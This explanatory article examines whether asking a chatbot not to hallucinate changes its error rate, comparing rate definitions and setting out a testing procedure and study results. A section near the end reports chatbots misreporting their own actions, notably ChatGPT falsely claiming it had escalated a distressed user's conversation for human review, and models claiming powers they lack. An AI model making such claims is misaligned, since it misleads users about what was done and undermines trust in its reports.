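# Can a user change a chatbot's hallucination rate by asking?

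## What a hallucination rate measures and what an instruction could change

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue, and they can describe an invented court case as fluently as a real one. Many users try to prevent hallucinations by adding "do not make anything up" or "say so if you don't know" to a question. Developers put similar lines into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts.

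Asking a chatbot to answer only if it knows can fail completely. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. Three replies from one model in May 2025 prove little about instructions in general. A firmer conclusion requires defining what counts as a hallucination and which total the rate is a share of.

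Researchers have been loose about what counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% of them defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. The distinction matters for anyone testing an instruction. A wrong answer phrased as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" gives the reader a reason to check it, which a flat "1987" does not.

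### Four kinds of hallucination

An error from ignorance is a wrong answer to a question whose answer is not stored in the model. Kalai's birthday is probably a case of this for DeepSeek-V3. An error despite knowledge is a wrong answer to a question that the same model answers correctly under other prompts. Nobody can tell the two apart from a single reply, so Kim and colleagues propose repeating the question with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", their name for an error despite knowledge. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call it a "confabulation" and take the fact to be absent or inaccessible.

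They used 30 paraphrases of each question and found that the labels stabilized after about ten. Another paraphrase can still change a label, but only from ignorance to knowledge, so the measured share of ignorance is an upper limit. A lucky guess on one of the 30 paraphrases would also count as knowledge, which is a concern for questions with few possible answers.

Other hallucinations depart from a text the user supplied, as when a model summarises a contract and includes a clause that the contract lacks. Here the model needs no stored fact, since the text contains the evidence. Still others occur when a model accepts a false premise in the question. In a well-known example from psychology, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

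The Moses question also shows that the kinds overlap, because whoever answers "two" accepts a false premise despite knowing better. Developers still measure some of them separately. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on tests published with the model in April 2026, has separate sections for factual hallucinations, false premises and "input hallucinations". An instruction that helps with one kind may do nothing for another. For example, "Use only the attached document" is a sensible instruction for questions about a contract, but it doesn't help a model recall someone's birthday.

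### Three rates

A reply to a question with a single right answer is correct, wrong, or an abstention, in which the model declines to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives all three shares for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%.

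There are at least three defensible ways to measure how often a model hallucinates. Let C, W and A be the shares of correct replies, wrong replies and abstentions, which add up to 1. The first rate, W, is the share of all questions that end in a wrong answer. The second, W/(C + W), is the share of answers that are wrong, and it is the one that matters to a reader deciding whether to believe an answer. The third, W/(W + A), excludes the questions the model got right and measures how often it answered the rest wrongly instead of abstaining.

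| Model and test | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained | Wrong, of questions answered | Wrong, of replies not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |

gpt-5-thinking-mini does better on every count, but the improvement looks enormous in the last column and moderate in the one before it, because the rates respond differently when a model simply abstains more often. Suppose o4-mini had picked 48% of the questions at random, answered those as before, and abstained on the rest. It would have been right on about 12% of all questions and wrong on about 36%. The wrong share of all questions would have halved, and the wrong share of replies not correct would have dropped from 99% to 41%, even though the model had used no judgement about when to abstain. Only the wrong share of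 questions answered would have stayed the same, at 76%. gpt-5-thinking-mini also answered 48% of the questions, but it got 22% of all questions right and 26% wrong. Its abstentions must therefore have fallen mostly on questions it would have got wrong, unless it knew much more than o4-mini, which its accuracy gives no reason to think.

Both of those are 2025 models. The most useful current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The test launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models gave only marginally more right answers than wrong ones. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped the questions that had become too easy, Artificial Analysis reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% correctly at its highest setting. Its net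 score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answers about 12% of all questions wrong. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had published figures for two earlier models in the same line, based on the older set of questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong, of all questions | Abstained or partly answered | Wrong, of fully right or wrong answers | Wrong, of replies not correct |
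|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 25% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 13% | about 57% |

Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" is the last column. By that measure Fable 5.1 looks distinctly worse than Fable 5, but it also answered more questions. Its right and wrong answers rose by the same amount, a little under two points each, so the net score did not change. Anthropic described the same tradeoff in its September 2026 system card, where Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

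A model that knows little can also score well in the last column. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the current list, 4% at its medium setting, but third place, at 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer whenever it doesn't know, even if that happens often. OpenAI makes the related point that a model that knows no Māori can easily say so, whereas one that knows some has to work out how sure it is.

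Published reports mix up these denominators. A DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which it defines as wrong answers divided by total answers. The two figures can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. If the 88% is instead a share of the replies that were not correct, about 40% of all the questions got a wrong answer, which fits the model's published net score of 13.

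### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model that has seen enough text rarely gets them wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help the model predict the next one. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, explain that the rules of grammar can be described compactly but a list of birthdays can't.

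A model's own probabilities can be used to sort statements into true and false. Kalai and colleagues prove that when half the statements are true and half are random errors, the share of errors in what the model writes is at least about twice the share of statements sorted wrongly. The bound has two correction terms, which are small when wrong statements far outnumber right ones (a birthday has 364 wrong dates) and when the model's probabilities match the training text. If the model has nothing to tell true from false, the sorting can be wrong nearly half the time, and then nearly everything it writes on the subject is an error.

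For arbitrary facts, the bound takes a simpler form that goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). It uses Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample estimates how much of the world the sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the training text contains no errors.

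The theorem concerns models straight out of pretraining. It doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every system, since, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that always says "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear several times in the training data, such as references to books and articles. Invented references therefore need some other explanation.

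After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers shape the model into an assistant and could in principle teach it to abstain. Here Kalai and colleagues blame the grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, and an abstention earns zero, so a guess pays however small p is. Even a random birthday has one chance in 365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that they examined grade in this all-or-nothing way and give no credit for "I don't know". (They would like tests to state a penalty for errors in the question itself, an idea that needs a section of its own.)

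The mathematical point about grading is beyond dispute, but the claim that grading explains why particular chatbots bluff is an inference, because the paper does not train the same model under each kind of grading and compare the results. The SimpleQA figures do show that the amount of bluffing can change. Between OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, accuracy fell by two percentage points while the error rate fell by 49.

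### Requests in words and settings of the machinery

A request gives the model more text to read, which is different from using settings to change how the software runs. Advice on avoiding hallucinations often lumps the two together.

The setting that comes up most is temperature. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one of them. Temperature, written T, changes the odds before the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose the model gives one date 60% and another 40%. At T = 1 those odds stay the same, at T = 0.5 they become 69% and 31%, and as T approaches zero the software picks the first date every time. Temperature never changes the ranking of the candidates, so if the most probable date is wrong, a temperature of zero produces that wrong date every time.

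Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They ran their questions with the software always choosing the most likely continuation, and again at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.7. Across these settings, replies from Llama models matched word for word only 34% of the time, but the labels for the kind of error agreed 85% of the time. So temperature mostly changed the wording rather than the type of error. A modest effect on the error rate remains possible, because the test went no higher than 0.7 and the rate could shift somewhat even with this much agreement between labels. Typing "set your temperature to zero" into a chat does not change the temperature, which is set in software outside the conversation.

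Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it replies, helps more with some questions than with others. Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length first, spelled the word out and reliably counted one. Extra reasoning seems to help much less when a model must recall a fact than when it can work out the answer. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answered 77% of questions correctly on its high setting and 79% at maximum, with wrong answers at 12% or 13% of all questions across the top three settings. Lower settings may differ more.

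Web search is the setting that can give the model outside facts, because it adds retrieved pages to the model's input. However, the model can misreport what it retrieves. Kim and colleagues found that errors caused by a lack of knowledge were the hardest to correct, even when the model was given outside knowledge. OpenAI adds that some questions can't be answered, however well a model searches and reasons.

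Words can sometimes reach these last two settings indirectly. Asked to work step by step, a model can write out more of its reasoning, and asked to look something up, it can call a search tool if the application provides one. That leaves four things that a request could plausibly change:

- **Which questions the model answers.** The request turns some answers into abstentions, or the reverse. How useful that is depends on whether the right answers survive, as the arithmetic on o4-mini showed.
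- **How firmly it words an answer.** There is room for improvement here. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer that it was in fact unsure of. But a hedge can also lower a measured rate on its own, if the grader files "maybe 1987" under uncertainty instead of error.
- **What evidence it consults**, whether a document the user has attached or pages from the web.
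- **How much checking it does** before it commits itself, which should help most where the model has the means to notice a mistake.

Rewording a request does not give the model a fact it lacks. If DeepSeek-V3 never learned Kalai's birthday, then without a search or a lucky guess, the best reply any instruction could have gotten from it was "I don't know".

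## How to test whether an instruction changes the rate

A useful instruction turns wrong answers into abstentions and leaves the correct ones unchanged. Testing this requires asking the same questions with and without the instruction and counting what changes. A developer can automate the test, and a user can do a smaller version by hand.

### The procedure

1. Choose questions with short, known answers, ranging from easy to obscure. If they are all easy, the model makes few errors for the instruction to prevent. If they are all obscure, it has few correct answers to lose. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used 500 trivia questions and 500 questions spread evenly over ten levels of popularity.
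2. Invent some people, places and books and ask about those too, after a web search confirms that nothing real shares their names. Any specific answer to these questions is a hallucination. Report them separately from the answerable ones.
3. Write down the wordings and the marking rules before seeing any replies, so that the results can't influence them.
4. Run every question with no instruction, with the instruction, with an irrelevant instruction of about the same length, and with several paraphrases of the instruction. Start a new conversation each time, turn off any memory feature, and keep to one version of the model.
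5. Repeat every question several times under each condition.
6. Mark each reply as correct, wrong or abstained, without looking at which condition it came from.
7. Compare each question with itself across the conditions, and then compute the rates.

The irrelevant instruction is a control, because adding any sentence might change how a model replies. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a control to test whether a reminder about a reasoning error changed a model's internal activity for the intended reason. It compares that reminder with one of similar length that only asked for things like a clear, properly formatted choice. Both reminders altered activity related to structure and instructions, but only the one about the error substantially increased activity related to analysis and causal reasoning.

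For a hallucination test, it would be safer to use a control instruction that doesn't mention formatting. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that when a line telling GPT-4o how to format its reply was removed, the share of questions it got right in all 100 attempts fell by about nine percentage points. A request to use British spelling is probably a safe control.

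The same experiment shows why one reply per question isn't enough. Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o, now an older model, 198 graduate-level science questions 100 times each under every wording. Many of its answers varied between attempts, even at a temperature of zero. On one question, it gave the correct answer 61 percentage points more often with "Please answer the following question" than with "I order you to answer the following question". On another, it did so 63 points less often. Over the whole set, the difference was negligible. Testing politeness on a single question could therefore have led to either conclusion.

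Repeating a question is no substitute for having many questions. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, give the standard formula for the number a test needs:

n = z² m(1 − m) / ε²

If a tester expects a rate of about 35%, measuring it to within three percentage points at 95% confidence takes roughly 970 questions. With 50 questions typed in by hand, the margin of error is about 13 points, so only a large effect would show up.

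### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. A model gets 1,000 answerable questions, first without an instruction and then with "If you aren't sure, say you don't know." The last column shows what would happen if the model received no instruction and a program randomly withheld answers until only as many remained as in the middle column.

| | No instruction | With the instruction | Random withholding |
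|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 480 | 379 |
| Wrong | 350 | 120 | 221 |
| Abstained | 50 | 400 | 400 |
| Coverage | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 35% | 12% | 22% |
| Wrong, of questions answered | 37% | 20% | 37% |
| Wrong, of replies not correct | 88% | 23% | 36% |

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers instead of abstaining. The instruction cut the number of wrong answers by about two thirds, but withholding answers at random cuts it by more than a third. The fair comparison is between the last two columns, which have the same coverage. The instruction leaves 101 fewer wrong answers and 101 more correct ones than random withholding would, because the model abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong.

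The user loses 120 correct answers and avoids 230 wrong ones, or nearly two errors avoided for each correct answer lost. That would be a poor trade in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, but perhaps a very good one for questions about drug doses.

Totals can hide changes in opposite directions, which is why the procedure follows each question. Suppose the 1,000 questions break down like this:

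| Reply without the instruction | Correct with it | Wrong with it | Abstained with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (600) | 465 | 15 | 120 |
| Wrong (350) | 15 | 100 | 235 |
| Abstained (50) | 0 | 5 | 45 |

Here 15 wrong answers became correct and 15 correct answers became wrong, so the model got no better at answering. The whole improvement came from abstention. Those 30 changes may have nothing to do with the instruction, since answers also vary between runs of the same prompt. Running the "no instruction" condition twice shows roughly how many changes to expect by chance.

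Comparing answers to the same questions with and without the instruction also makes the test more precise. The share of wrong answers falls by 23 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.9 points. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin would be about 3.6 points.

### Matched coverage and the risk-coverage curve

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why a single score isn't enough to tell which of two models abstains better. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second. But the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. To find out, one has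 to compare the models at matched coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered.

A risk-coverage curve allows this comparison at every level. Risk here is the share of answers that are wrong. To draw the curve for the worked example, the tester gives each of the model's 950 original answers a confidence score, which might come from the model's output probabilities, and ranks the answers by score. The tester then computes the risk for the top tenth of the answers, then for the top two tenths, and so on, and plots risk against coverage.

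If the scores are worthless, the curve is flat at 37%, because withholding answers at random doesn't change the risk. If they are perfect, the risk stays at zero up to 60% coverage, when the model has given all 600 of its correct answers, and then climbs to 37% at 95% coverage. The instruction produced a risk of 20% at 60% coverage, which is a little under half of the way from random to perfect selection.

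Real scores fall between these extremes, so they set a higher standard than chance does. If the curve passes through 15% at 60% coverage, withholding the least confident answers would have worked better than the instruction, even though the instruction clearly beat random withholding. A stricter wording gives another point on the same chart. If that point has lower coverage and lies on the curve, the stricter wording has reduced errors only by withholding more answers. The wording has improved the choice of which answers to withhold only if the point lies below the curve.

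### How results mislead

On a test made up entirely of invented people and books, any instruction that increases abstention improves the score. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight current models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. One version of each question included the correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one. When the correct answer was available, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Removing it raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically clear for only two models. Astra would have looked the most careful of the eight if the test had included only questions without a correct answer, but it abstained almost as often when the correct answer was available.

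The result can also depend on the exact wording of the instruction. Moon gave 12 versions of small open models a prompt that told them to abstain if they were less than 75% likely to be right, and on average they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Two testers, one using each prompt, would have reached opposite conclusions about whether these models will abstain when told to.

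Wordings also transfer poorly between models. In Kumaran and colleagues' *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that had worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention when the prompt demanded 100% confidence. That suited their study of how confidence affects abstention, but the best of 20 wordings is a poor guide to what an ordinary user's wording will do. A tester who wants the best wording should choose it using half of the questions and measure its effect on the other half.

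Researchers often skip this kind of check. In their October 2026 review of 91 papers on hallucination, Kim and colleagues found that 41 had tested whether errors persisted when the prompt changed. The other 50 had not, or the question did not apply to them. The omission matters most for papers that blame missing knowledge, because some of the errors might have gone away with a reworded question. The review classified 48 papers as saying that models needed outside knowledge or retraining to fix at least some errors, and 41 of those reported no test of different prompts.

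Paraphrasing a prompt can introduce errors. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested whether models would abandon their answers when challenged. Models appeared to do so 0.9% of the time with one wording of the challenge, and 25% to 30% of the time with three others that were meant to be equivalent but left out an explicit request to reconsider. For example, when told that their friends disagreed, models replied that they had no friends, and the grader counted this as abandoning the answer. Such objections made up between 50% and 99% of the recorded abandonments, depending on the model. The researchers kept the wordings, because changing them after seeing the data would have spoiled the test, and regraded the suspect replies.

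Hedged answers cause a related problem because studies grade them differently. Kim and colleagues put "I am not sure but maybe..." in the same class as "I don't know". The grading template in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) counts a wrong answer as wrong however much the model hedges it. If the instruction in the worked example had only added "I'm not sure, but" to 230 of the 350 wrong answers, the count would fall to 120 under the first rule and stay at 350 under the second. A fourth mark for hedged answers lets the tester report the rate both ways.

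In the review by Kim and colleagues, adding the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know" to their set of test prompts cut the share of errors classed as confabulation from 36% to 4%. But a question drops out of that class if the model expresses uncertainty in response to even one of the many prompts. The result shows that models can often express uncertainty about these questions, but a user who types the instruction may not see confident errors fall by the same amount.

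Most large tests use a language model as the grader, and its grades can differ from a person's. When a person checked the grader in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, the two disagreed on 16% of replies. In 10 of those 16 cases, the grader labeled the reply an abstention and the person did not. That split could easily be chance, but if the grader does label too many replies as abstentions, any instruction that adds hedges will look better than it is.

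Moon checked the main grader more thoroughly, comparing it with human-checked labels on 240 randomly chosen replies. The grader agreed with the labels on 97% of them, and a second language model agreed on 95%. A simple program that looked for matching names and set phrases such as "I abstain" agreed on only 84%, and switching to it reversed two of the study's main results. Both results concerned whether the models' abstentions matched their own assessments of what they knew, which is close to what a test of selection measures. Anyone short of time should at least read a random sample of the grader's decisions from every condition.

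### Why the chatbot's own assurance is no evidence

A chatbot told to set its hallucinations to zero may well reply, "I have set hallucinations to zero." No such setting exists, and the chatbot gives this reply because agreement is a likely continuation of a request.

Models do badly even at describing settings that do exist. When Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, then asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and judge from it whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting was. They were no more accurate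 than chance, or than other models judging from the same text. All the models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

More recent models have the same trouble predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine tests, including how often they gave in to pushback or lied under pressure. Each model also predicted its own rates from a description of the situation. The correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched the measured rates just as well. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent. The largest models did not do detectably better than the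 small ones.

None of the nine tests measured hallucination rates. The closest was a test of accuracy on different subjects, where the correlation was 0.06. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gives more direct evidence about error rates. Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of success at 1,140 programming tasks before trying them, and every model overestimated its success rate. A model's confidence in one answer can still be informative, which is why a risk-coverage curve can work. An overall error rate is harder for a model to report because it depends on behaviour across many conversations, and the model has access only to the current one.

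Chatbots also claim to have taken actions that they can't take. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, describes one case. In May 2025, ChatGPT had spent weeks encouraging a user named Allan Brooks in the delusion that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised this and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally". When he asked whether that was true, it only added detail. It said that it had manually triggered a moderation flag, and hours later it said that the conversation was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a review or see whether automatic flags exist.

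Chatbots did this before 2025, and newer models still do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) draws on logs of earlier chatbots, in which one told a user that it had set a reminder and another that it had tested some code on a website. Lee (2026), in *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, cast eight models as assistants at places such as a bar or a restaurant, without telling them what they could and couldn't do. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 claimed powers they lacked in 97% to 100% of sessions when two diners argued over a table, but in 0% to 17% when a single diner described the dispute. These rates don't carry over to ordinary chats, because the assigned role invites such claims and Lee also counted offers of help that the model couldn't provide.

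A promise to stop hallucinating could still affect later replies, since it stays in the conversation as part of the model's input. The procedure can measure this effect by running the same questions with and without the promise.

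## Asking for fewer fabrications in plain words

By early August 2024, a Reddit user had found files in a test version of macOS 15.1 that looked like the system prompts for Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, noted which folder they came from. The headline of Mora's *Apple Accidentally Leaves Some of Its AI Prompts Out in the Open* included one line from the files, "Do Not Hallucinate". According to heise online's *AI*, a news report on the same files, the line caused arguments in AI forums, and some experts doubted that a model could follow it reliably. But the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg has argued that the request is sensible.

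The files show that Apple's developers thought the line worth including, but not whether it helped.

In its developer documentation, as of October 2025, Anthropic recommends a different request, which is to give Claude explicit permission to admit uncertainty. It says this "can drastically reduce false information" but gives no figures. In its example, the user asks Claude to analyse a report on a possible takeover and to reply "I don't have enough information to confidently assess this" if it is unsure or the report leaves something out. Anthropic warns on the same page that such techniques don't eliminate hallucinations.

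A bare prohibition such as Apple's rules out a result without giving the model an alternative. Asking for accuracy or warning about the consequences of a mistake makes being right sound more important. Permission to say "I don't know" adds a reply that the model might otherwise treat as unwelcome. Real prompts often combine the three, as do many experiments, so it is hard to attribute an effect to any one phrase.

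### Appeals to accuracy

A model can get a question wrong that it is able to answer, even when the prompt demands the truth. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) measured these errors in three small open models from 2024. The researchers asked each model every question six times and kept the ones it got right every time. That left about 16,000 questions per model from the TriviaQA dataset and between 7,000 and 8,000 from the Natural Questions dataset.

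They then asked these questions again with ten prompts that demanded truthfulness, such as "Create responses that are truthful and meticulously accurate." Llama-3.1-8B had previously named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with that prompt it answered "Arctic fox".

Another prompt encouraged carelessness. It contained deliberate typos, said that guessing was better than leaving a blank, and described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. For each model, the table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong with this prompt.

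| Model | TriviaQA, truthful prompts | TriviaQA, careless prompt | Natural Questions, truthful prompts | Natural Questions, careless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 6.2% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 12.3% |

The models did better with the truthful prompts every time, but never by more than three percentage points. Llama did slightly better on TriviaQA with prompts written in the style of various personas, such as a hesitant and rambling user (4.9% wrong), than with prompts that demanded accuracy.

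The experiment shows that a demand for accuracy leaves many of these errors in place. It doesn't show that asking for the truth causes errors, because the comparison didn't include a prompt without an instruction, and a question that a model has answered correctly six times can still go wrong on the seventh. The first round also included three worked examples in each prompt, and the later rounds only one. The model names suggest versions not yet trained to follow instructions, so a modern chatbot may respond more strongly.

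Rewording the demand may not help much either. Of all the errors a given model made under two different kinds of prompt, only 29% to 47% occurred under both, so a new wording fixes some mistakes and introduces others. Simhi and colleagues also found that models made some of these errors with high certainty. An instruction that begins "if you are unsure" doesn't apply to those errors.

The models in that experiment had little room to decline, since each had to give an answer of a few words. An appeal to honesty can have more effect when the model is allowed to abstain. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. The main model was GPT-5 mini, set to do as little reasoning as possible, though an appendix gives its identifier as "gpt-5.5" without explanation. Both prompts allowed "I don't know", asked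 for a confidence score and stated the points for each outcome. One also included five principles about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity.

| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No principles | 40% | 29% | 31% | 42% |
| "Always tell the truth" only | about 36% | about 22% | about 41% | 38% |
| All five principles | 36% | 20% | 44% | 36% |

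(The paper doesn't give coverage for the middle row, but it follows from the points that the model scored.)

The five principles reduced correct answers by about four per hundred questions and wrong answers by about nine. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have left 33% correct and 24% wrong, so the model was somewhat better than chance at choosing which answers to withhold. A single sentence about telling the truth had much of the same effect. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing "do not hallucinate", although the rest of the prompt already encouraged the model to abstain.

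Whenever the model abstained, it also had to give its best guess. With those guesses counted, it was wrong on 55.5% of all questions without the principles and 55.0% with them. The principles changed which questions the model answered but had almost no effect on how many it could get right.

### Warnings about the consequences of a mistake

A stronger appeal states the consequences of a wrong answer. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste tested such a warning in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), using questions about images and long documents. They took existing questions and made about half unanswerable, for example by hiding part of a picture, removing a page or inserting a contradiction. The image set had 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable questions, and the document set had 837 and 689.

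The standard prompt allowed the models to abstain but didn't press them to. The other prompt applied increasing pressure and stated consequences for incorrect replies. The table shows results without and then with the warning, for the versions that asked only for an answer and a brief explanation.

| Model | Questions about | Answerable ones answered correctly | Unanswerable ones on which it abstained |
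|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Images | 61% → 60% | 1% → 42% |
| GPT-5 | Images | 68% → 62% | 5% → 37% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Images | 50% → 47% | 4% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Documents | 67% → 65% | 17% → 71% |
| GPT-5 | Documents | 63% → 61% | 2% → 54% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B-VL | Documents | 58% → 60% | 4% → 38% |

The improvement is large and the loss is small. The largest loss was on images, where GPT-5 gave six or seven fewer correct answers per hundred answerable questions, but it also stopped inventing answers to about a third of the unanswerable ones.

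The totals for Claude on documents suggest that the warning made it abstain selectively, not just more often. With the warning, it abstained on about 79 of the 837 answerable questions, up from about 14, but gave only about 23 fewer correct answers. If it had picked those 65 extra abstentions at random, it would have lost about 44 correct answers. Abstention rose to 9% on answerable questions, compared with 71% on unanswerable ones. Claude could tell the two groups apart reasonably well, but without the warning it mostly answered anyway.

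Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that the models have signs of uncertainty that they normally suppress. A simpler test also supports this. The researchers left out the warning, asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, and counted any answer scored 3 or below as an abstention. GPT-5 then abstained on 59% of the unanswerable document questions and still got 62% of the answerable ones right. Both figures are slightly better than with the warning, but the researchers chose the cutoff of 3 because it worked best on these same questions.

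The warning worked much better when the missing evidence was obvious. Given the warning and a request to reason step by step, Claude abstained on 86% of the document questions whose evidence the researchers had removed, but on only 38% of those where they had added a contradiction. With images, it abstained on 79% of questions that made no sense for the picture and on 26% of those where part of the picture was missing. When some evidence remained, Claude tended to try to answer from it.

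These rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the screening favoured unanswerable questions that models like those tested can recognise. Two models from the same families screened the questions, and a question passed automatically when both recognised that it had no answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and their successors may need less prompting or respond differently to it.

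The warning came from earlier text-only work. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) found that strict instructions about abstaining could improve both abstention and overall performance when the model also reasoned step by step. More powerful models improved more than smaller ones.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

Zong and colleagues also tested a prompt that gave the model permission to abstain, without points, principles or a request for confidence. It included the line "If you truly don't know, first say 'I don't know'", and asked for a best guess after any abstention. The comparison prompt only asked the question. They used both PopQA and SimpleQA-Verified, a harder set of short factual questions. Each cell shows the result without permission, then with it.

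| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, PopQA | 56% → 48% | 44% → 23% | 0% → 30% | 44% → 33% |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 45% → 23% | 52% → 6% | 3% → 71% | 53% → 22% |
| Llama-3-8B, PopQA | 31% → under 1% | 66% → under 1% | 4% → over 99% | 68% → 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, SimpleQA-Verified | 27% → 20% | 73% → 42% | 0% → 38% | 73% → 68% |
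| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA-Verified | 13% → 3% | 87% → 13% | 0% → 84% | 87% → 82% |
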